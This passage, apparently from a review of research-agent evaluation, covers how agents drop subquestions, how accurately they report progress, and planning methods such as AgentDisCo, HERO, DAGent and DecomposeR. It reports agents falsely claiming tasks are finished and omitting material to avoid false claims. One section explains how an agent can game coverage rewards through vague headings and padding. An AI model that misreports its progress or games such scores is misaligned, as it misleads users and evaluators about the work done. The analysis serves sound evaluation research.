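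A detector like this checks only what the agent wrote. If the agent skips the subquestion about subsidies and never mentions it, the detector has no false claim to find. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims would encourage them to leave things out. An evaluator of research reports should therefore check each claim against the record and each planned subquestion against the report.

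The 37% figure may not apply to research agents. The reports came from public software projects whose developers had chosen to share their sessions, and the researchers present the figure as a description of their sample. Code is also easier to evaluate. An evaluator can check whether a file has the new dropdown, but people can disagree about how many searches amount to a review of the available funding.

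### Progress reports during a task

An agent may also report its progress while it is still working. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, tested such reports with simulated customers who needed help with telecom problems. The agent had to end each message with a tag showing whether it was gathering information, ready to act, partway through or finished. The researchers determined the correct tag from the state of the simulated system, not from what the agent wrote. Before the agent acted, they accepted either of the first two tags because the system's state couldn't distinguish them.

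The table shows how often the agents gave the correct tag:

| Model | Before acting | Partway through | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 | 91–99% | 6–12% | 87–89% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96% | 42% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 48% |

The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra come from scoring that allowed a formatting error in their replies. Under the strict rules, none of GPT-6 Astra's tags counted.

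Older models made most of their errors in the middle of the task, while GPT-6 Astra often failed to recognise that it had finished. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 were also less accurate at the end than in the middle. An evaluator who tested progress reports at only one point could easily draw the wrong conclusion about a model.

Most of these errors understated the agent's progress, which might waste time but wouldn't hide a skipped step. Among the five models that did worst at the middle stage, 82–90% of the wrong tags there named an earlier stage. The other 10–18% marked the task as finished when it wasn't, which could hide an unanswered subquestion.

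In a separate test with scripted scheduling and customer-support tasks, the rate of false completion claims rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models when the researchers removed a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. The task was no closer to completion. This could matter for research systems in which a lead agent delegates subquestions to a subagent, because the lead agent might treat the work as done once it has handed it over. But nobody has shown that this happens, and the test changed two things at once.

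Research is also harder to check than these tasks because no simulated system records when the work on subsidies is complete. The evaluator has to decide in advance what counts as complete, such as finding the eligibility rules and payment rates for every scheme open to the city. Wang and colleagues advise checking progress reports against independent evidence of the task's state, where such evidence exists. For a research agent, that evidence would be the searches and sources in the record.

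### What an evaluator can't check when traces are hidden

Some providers don't show the agent's plan, its execution record or either one. What an evaluator can learn depends on what is visible:

| Visible documents | What the evaluator can check | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Report only | Which items on a reference list are missing, and whether cited sources support the claims | Whether the agent planned, searched for or found the missing items |
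| Plan and report | Which planned subquestions are missing from the report | Whether the agent researched them, and whether its statements about its work are true |
| Record and report | Which findings the agent left out, and which conclusions lack support | Whether the agent planned a subquestion that it never searched for |
| All three, with every version of the plan | At which stage a subquestion disappeared | Why the agent dropped it, unless it recorded a reason |

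Evaluators often run into these limits. DeepHalluBench and *ADRA-Bank* left some agents out of their plan scores because those agents' plans were hidden, and *MiroEval* can't assess the research process of a closed system that doesn't show its intermediate work.

Partial records can also distort comparisons between agents. Suppose two agents do the same research on subsidies, but one provider displays every search and the other displays only a short summary. More of the second agent's report will appear to lack support. Some of the differences in *MiroEval*'s report-to-process scores may therefore reflect what providers show. An evaluator who finds no search for subsidies in a summary should write that the visible record has none, rather than that the agent never looked.

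A user can ask the agent to write out its plan and save a copy before the research begins. The evaluator can then compare the plan with the report, but still can't check the work in between if the record of it is hidden. The plan also may not show all the reasoning behind it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their working. If depot charging is missing from the plan, the evaluator can conclude that the agent didn't commit to studying it, but not that the model never considered it.

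## Methods that fill gaps before the report is written

An evaluator who finds depot charging missing from a finished report can only point out the gap, but a developer can try to get the agent to add the question itself, before or during the research or through training.

An early result suggests that better subquestions improve answers. In 2024, Xie and colleagues tried four ways of using core subquestions in a system that retrieves passages and writes an answer from them. The best one used them to both retrieve and rerank passages, and its answers had a 74% win rate over a baseline without subquestions. Because the baseline had no subquestions, the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing core ones. The method also can't add a core subquestion that is missing from the model's list.

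### A critic that scores the outline

Jin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDisCo*, split planning between two agents. Starting from the user's question, they work in rounds:

1. The critic lists key points that the report should cover and writes search queries for each.
2. The generator runs the queries and drafts an outline with sources.
3. The critic scores the outline, explains the score, and adds key points and queries where it finds gaps.
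4. The generator searches again and revises the outline.

Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the score passes a threshold or the agents reach a maximum number of rounds. The critic can change or add key points, but the system discourages it from deleting any, so a subquestion is less likely to disappear. Another agent then writes the report from the highest-scoring outline.

Jin and colleagues tested this stage by running up to three rounds while keeping the writing method the same. Report scores on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 expert-written tasks, rose with each round, especially for comprehensiveness. Each round also adds searches, so some of the gain may come from extra material rather than the critic's judgment. The test scored only the reports, so it can't show how many missing subquestions the critic added to the outline.

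On another benchmark, DeepResearchGym, a model judge gave AgentDisCo's reports 100 out of 100 for breadth. That score is weak evidence that nothing was missing, because the system in the next section scored 9.8 out of 10 for breadth on the same benchmark, yet its reports included only 68% of the key points taken from pages that users had clicked.

In the paper's worked example, the user asks how much elderly people in Japan will spend on "clothing, food, housing, and transportation". The critic detects that the outline's coverage of housing is too thin and requests more searches. This is useful, but the user had already named housing. It is harder to identify a subquestion the user hasn't named, such as depot charging when the question mentions only buses.

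### Choosing subquestions with a coverage formula

Asking a model for varied subquestions often produces several versions of the same one. *Improving Completeness in Deep Research Agents through Targeted Enrichment* (Wonnink, 2026), a University of Amsterdam master's thesis hosted on TREC's website, addresses this problem with a system called HERO. HERO has a model write more candidate subquestions than it needs, then uses a formula to pick the set that best represents the whole pool.

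For each candidate in the pool, the formula takes the larger of two numbers:

- 0.6 × the candidate's similarity to the user's question
- the candidate's similarity to the nearest subquestion chosen so far

The set's score is the sum of these numbers over the pool. In an invented example, the pool for the bus question has four candidates: purchase price, maintenance cost, fuel savings and depot charging. Purchase price has a similarity of 0.8 to both maintenance cost and fuel savings, which have a similarity of 0.7 to each other. Depot charging has a similarity of 0.2 to all three. Every candidate has a similarity of 0.5 to the user's question, so none contributes less than 0.3.

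The pair of purchase price and maintenance cost scores 1 + 1 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 3.1. The pair of purchase price and depot charging scores 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 1 = 3.6, so HERO would pick the second pair. HERO adds one subquestion at a time, always the one that raises the score most. For this type of formula, this procedure always reaches at least 63% of the best possible score.

This guarantee applies only to candidates in the pool. If the model never generates depot charging as a candidate, the formula can't select it, however well the selected set represents the other candidates.

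After researching each chosen subquestion, HERO looks for gaps in its summary and runs follow-up searches. Wonnink tested both parts on 20 questions by measuring the share of key points in the final reports:

| Version | Key points in the report | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 66.0% | 16.7 |
| No follow-up searches | 62.4% | 21.0 |
| Random choice from the pool | 60.7% | 21.1 |

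Wonnink concludes that both parts help, which may well be true, but the evidence is weak. With 20 questions and a standard deviation of 21 points, each average has a standard error of nearly 5 points, about as large as the differences between the versions. The version without follow-up searches also did less research.

A pool of varied subquestions doesn't help if all of them rest on the same misreading of the question. HERO was asked what role "indians" played in the wars for empire, which meant Native Americans. It wrote about people from India in the British Empire, and its report included only 20% of the key points.

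The user's framing had a similar effect. When asked whether the death penalty should be legal, HERO supported all seven key points against it. When asked why it should be allowed, HERO supported 10 of the 12 key points in favour and contradicted two of the four against. This happened even though the follow-up agent had instructions to look for contradictory evidence.

### Growing the plan during the research

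In *DAGent*, a lead agent called the orchestrator starts with a small batch of tasks instead of a full plan. Each finished task returns an answer, a short explanation, a confidence score from 0 to 1 and a list of remaining uncertainties. The orchestrator marks each task "Success", "Uncertain" or "Not Found", retries weak ones up to twice, and adds new tasks based on the results so far. The research ends when the orchestrator schedules a task that writes the answer.

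The developers compared this with two other ways of planning in the same system, using the model Qwen3-32B. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers on BrowseComp-Plus (BrowseComp questions with a fixed collection of documents), GAIA and xbench-DeepSearch (questions in Chinese):

| Planning method | BrowseComp-Plus | GAIA | xbench-DeepSearch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grow the plan in batches | 47.3 | 55.3 | 65.0 | 55.9 |
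| Write a full plan, then patch it | 42.0 | 50.5 | 61.0 | 51.2 |
| Write one plan and never change it | 33.3 | 42.7 | 55.0 | 43.7 |

The best and worst methods differ by 12.2 points. Being able to change the plan at all accounts for 7.5 of those points, and growing the plan from the start adds the other 4.7. These figures come from single runs on 100 to 150 questions per benchmark, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but the methods rank in the same order on all three benchmarks.

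The results are weak evidence about coverage of open questions. Each test question has a checkable answer, and research that doesn't contribute to it counts as wasted. By this standard, patching a full plan wasted between 25% and 40% of its tasks, compared with 18% to 25% when the plan grew in batches. For the bus question, some of those extra tasks might cover what the city needs to know.

The three marks also apply only to existing tasks. If cost, range and emissions are all marked "Success", the orchestrator can write the answer without considering the depot. The list of uncertainties offers the best chance of avoiding this. An agent studying range might note that its figures assume overnight charging, and the orchestrator could turn that note into a new task.

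### Giving every subquestion a status

Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026), in *MuninAI*, describe a research assistant that scientific groups run on their own computers. Its deep research tool stores the plan as a list of subquestions, each with notes, evidence and a status of open, resolved or unresolvable. The agent picks an open subquestion, searches, reads, writes notes and updates the status. It can also add subquestions as it learns more.

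The run normally ends when no subquestions remain open, and a budget limit stops it if that never happens. In an earlier version without a written plan, the model made repetitive sequences of tool calls.

This addresses the bus agent's failure to study subsidies after planning to. The subquestion would stay open until the agent dealt with it, and the system can tell the user about any subquestions it couldn't resolve. But telling the user that a subquestion is unresolvable is only useful if the system also gives the reason. MuninAI's tool for reading papers distinguishes a paper that doesn't contain the answer from one that it couldn't open or that lies outside the collection being searched. A city would likewise want to know whether no grant exists or the grant website didn't load.

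Depot charging would still be missing if the agent never added it to the list of subquestions. The writer can't fix this, because it may reorder or merge sections but can't create one that has no matching subquestion. This rule prevents unsupported sections, but it also makes omissions from the final list permanent.

Fischer and colleagues don't report testing the status record on either plans or reports. The full assistant answered 87% of 199 literature questions correctly, compared with 39% for the same model without tools. But the questions were multiple-choice, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the status record. The reason to use it is its design, which at least makes dropped subquestions easy to see.

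### Rewarding the planner in training

In *DecomposeR*, Hussain, Wu and Lu (2026) train a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write better plans. For each of 1,432 training questions, a stronger model searches the web and writes a rubric of points a response should cover. The planner writes a plan, sees the first search results and revises it. It then receives a reward based on the revised plan, before anyone writes an answer.

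A plan with an invalid structure gets no reward. For a valid plan, the reward combines how well the plan matches the rubric, whether its search queries are relevant and distinct, and whether it includes many searches and combines their results across branches.

To isolate planning, Hussain and colleagues had GPT-4.1 carry out plans from four planners and write the answers. The table gives benchmark scores for those answers:

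| Planner | DeepResearch Bench | HealthBench | ResearchQA-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained only on example plans | 35.4 | 36.0 | 61.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, also rewarded for the final answer | 37.5 | 37.3 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, also rewarded for the plan | 39.8 | 39.7 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5, with a planning prompt | 39.5 | 40.3 | 68.5 |

In DecomposeR, rewarding the plan raised scores by 3.7 to 8.1 points over training on examples alone, and made a small model roughly as good a planner as GPT-5. The largest gain was on ResearchQA-Mini, whose grading criteria come from academic surveys. Of the systems here, DecomposeR offers the strongest evidence that better planning improves results, because the same model carried out every plan.

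But these scores still rate the answers, including their accuracy and quality, so they don't show how many core subquestions the better plans added. The planner also learns the rubric writer's idea of a complete answer. If the rubrics tend to leave out practical matters such as depots, the planner won't learn to include them from this training.

### How an agent can game a coverage target

Once a system optimises a coverage score, the score can rise without the research getting better. DecomposeR's coverage formula shows how this could happen:

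coverage = sum of (weight × similarity to the closest planned item) / sum of weights

Suppose a rubric for a question about electric buses gives equal weight to lifetime cost, winter range and depot charging. A plan has good matches for the first two, each with a similarity of 0.9. It has nothing on depot charging, but its closest item still has a similarity of 0.5 because it is also about electric buses. The plan scores (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.5) / 3, or 77%, even though it is missing a core subquestion.

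Adding "challenges for electric bus fleets" might raise the last similarity to 0.7 and the score to 83%. Adding a real subquestion about depot charging might raise the similarity to 0.9 and the score to 90%. The vague heading produces half the improvement without committing the agent to research depot charging. Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of matching can give too much credit to similar but incomplete content.

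Padding is even easier, since adding an item can never lower this score. Another part of the reward is 1 − 1/k, where k is the number of searches, so going from 6 searches to 12 raises it from 0.83 to 0.92. An irrelevant search can also raise the part that rewards variety, because it differs from the others.

Hussain and colleagues report that the planner ran more searches as training went on. The increase could reflect padding or better coverage, but padding alone probably wouldn't have improved GPT-4.1's answers so much.

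AgentDisCo has a similar ambiguity. In a further experiment, a coding agent repeatedly improved the critic's search strategy, guided partly by a "search coverage" score from another agent in the same system. Jin and colleagues compared that score with the quality of the final reports on 50 tasks:

| Rounds of improvement | Search coverage | Report score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.50 | 51.41 |
| 10 | 79.25 | 51.82 |
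| 20 | 82.05 | 52.11 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that the coverage score is a good target because coverage and report quality both rose, but coverage rose by almost 20 points and report quality by 0.7. The small gain may be more meaningful than it looks because the scales differ. The report score compares each report with a reference report and tends to stay near 50. The system may also have partly learned to exploit its own scorer.

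An agent can game a score for finished reports too, by writing a sentence or two on every item. The bus report could state that "depot charging requires adequate grid capacity". This is true and would satisfy a lenient judge, but it gives the city no information about its own depot.

### Making the score harder to game

The simplest protection is to train or tune an agent on one set of lists and evaluate it on another that neither the agent nor its scorer has seen. DecomposeR's evaluation comes close to this, because its three benchmarks have their own grading criteria. The planner's gains on them suggest that it learned more than how to match its training rubrics. For AgentDisCo, people could write lists for the same 50 tasks and check whether coverage of those lists also rose by close to 20 points.

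A hidden list doesn't discourage padding, since a plan with a hundred items will match many lists. For that, planned items that match nothing need a cost. One way is to combine coverage with the share of planned items that match the list, using F1 as in the tests on deleted lines. Here are three plans for the ten-item bus list:

| Plan | Items planned | List items covered | Planned items that match | F1 |
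|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 6 | 63% |
| Padded | 30 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 30 | 40% |
| Focused | 9 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 9 | 84% |

The padded and focused plans have equal coverage, but the padded plan has the lowest F1 score. The padding would also hurt the research, because an agent with 80 searches could run about nine for each item in the focused plan but fewer than three for each item in the padded one.

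Some unmatched items are good questions, so it's fairer to have a person review them and penalize only the irrelevant ones. This is practical for a single plan but too slow for training, which would have to use a small automatic penalty or a generous limit on the number of items.

DAGent discusses a related problem. Its training method gives full credit to tasks that feed into a correct final answer and half credit to the others, so an agent might try to connect every task to the answer. The paper argues that this wouldn't benefit the agent, because the orchestrator's reward doesn't grow with the number of connections and each unnecessary one adds irrelevant material for a later task to read. In the paper's training runs, the number of tasks fell while accuracy rose. Other developers could likewise avoid rewarding the number of subquestions.

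To keep a broad heading from counting for several items on the list, an evaluator can let each planned item match only one. "Challenges" could then count for depot charging or staff retraining, but not both. DecomposeR uses one-to-one matching at a later stage, when it checks whether each part of the research covers its key points. The rule is sometimes too strict. A well-written subquestion can cover two list items, so the evaluator may need to split it before matching.

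Requiring a minimum amount of evidence for each answer can help prevent thin answers. A question about depot charging, for example, might require figures for the depot's grid connection and the fleet's overnight demand. MuninAI's reading tool applies a basic version of this by requiring the exact sentence that supports each answer. About 9% of its positive answers still quoted a real sentence but misread it, so someone has to check the important answers.

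How the scores are averaged matters as well. When DecomposeR rewards the answering model, it combines the scores of the n branches like this:

score = n / (sum of 1 / (1 + branch score)) − 1

Suppose a report has four branches. If it covers two completely and omits the other two, it scores 4/3 − 1, or 33%. If it half-covers all four, it scores 50%. An ordinary average would give 50% in both cases. This scoring method discourages skipping a branch, but it encourages covering many branches superficially. If a branch had to be, say, 60% covered to earn any credit, the second report would score zero. The city might prefer that rule for core subquestions and a more lenient one for the rest.

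### Does a critic share the planner's blind spots?

Language models often overlook omissions when they review text, and a critic built on the same model as the planner may miss whatever the planner missed. AgentDisCo's main results come from a system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also the judge on DeepResearch Bench. If that model tends to omit a topic, the planner, critic and judge could all miss it, and the report's score wouldn't drop.

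Such a critic could plausibly help because recognising a gap is easier than planning from nothing. In AgentDisCo, the critic also has sources that weren't available when the agents wrote the first list. For example, an article about a city whose new buses sat idle for lack of chargers could lead any model to add a question about the depot.

Jin and colleagues' main experiments don't settle the matter. Rebuilding the system on Claude Opus 4.6 raised its score from 51.4 to 54.0, but it replaced the planner and the critic together, so their effects can't be separated.

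A direct test would keep the planner fixed and change only the critic. People would first write reference lists and identify, say, 100 core subquestions that the planner had missed. Two critics, one using the planner's model and one using a different model, would then review the same plans with the same sources. If the first proposed 20 of the missing subquestions and the second proposed 35, that would suggest that the planner's model has blind spots that the other model doesn't fully share.

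The test also needs a run in which the planner tries again without a critic, because plans vary between attempts. If the second attempt finds 18 of the missing subquestions, the same-model critic has added very little. The evaluator should count irrelevant suggestions too, because a critic could find every gap by proposing everything.

Testing critics on subquestions deleted from good plans would be easier than testing them on ones the planner missed by itself, but it would measure a different ability. The planner's model had already thought of the deleted subquestions, so a critic using the same model would probably find them easier to restore.
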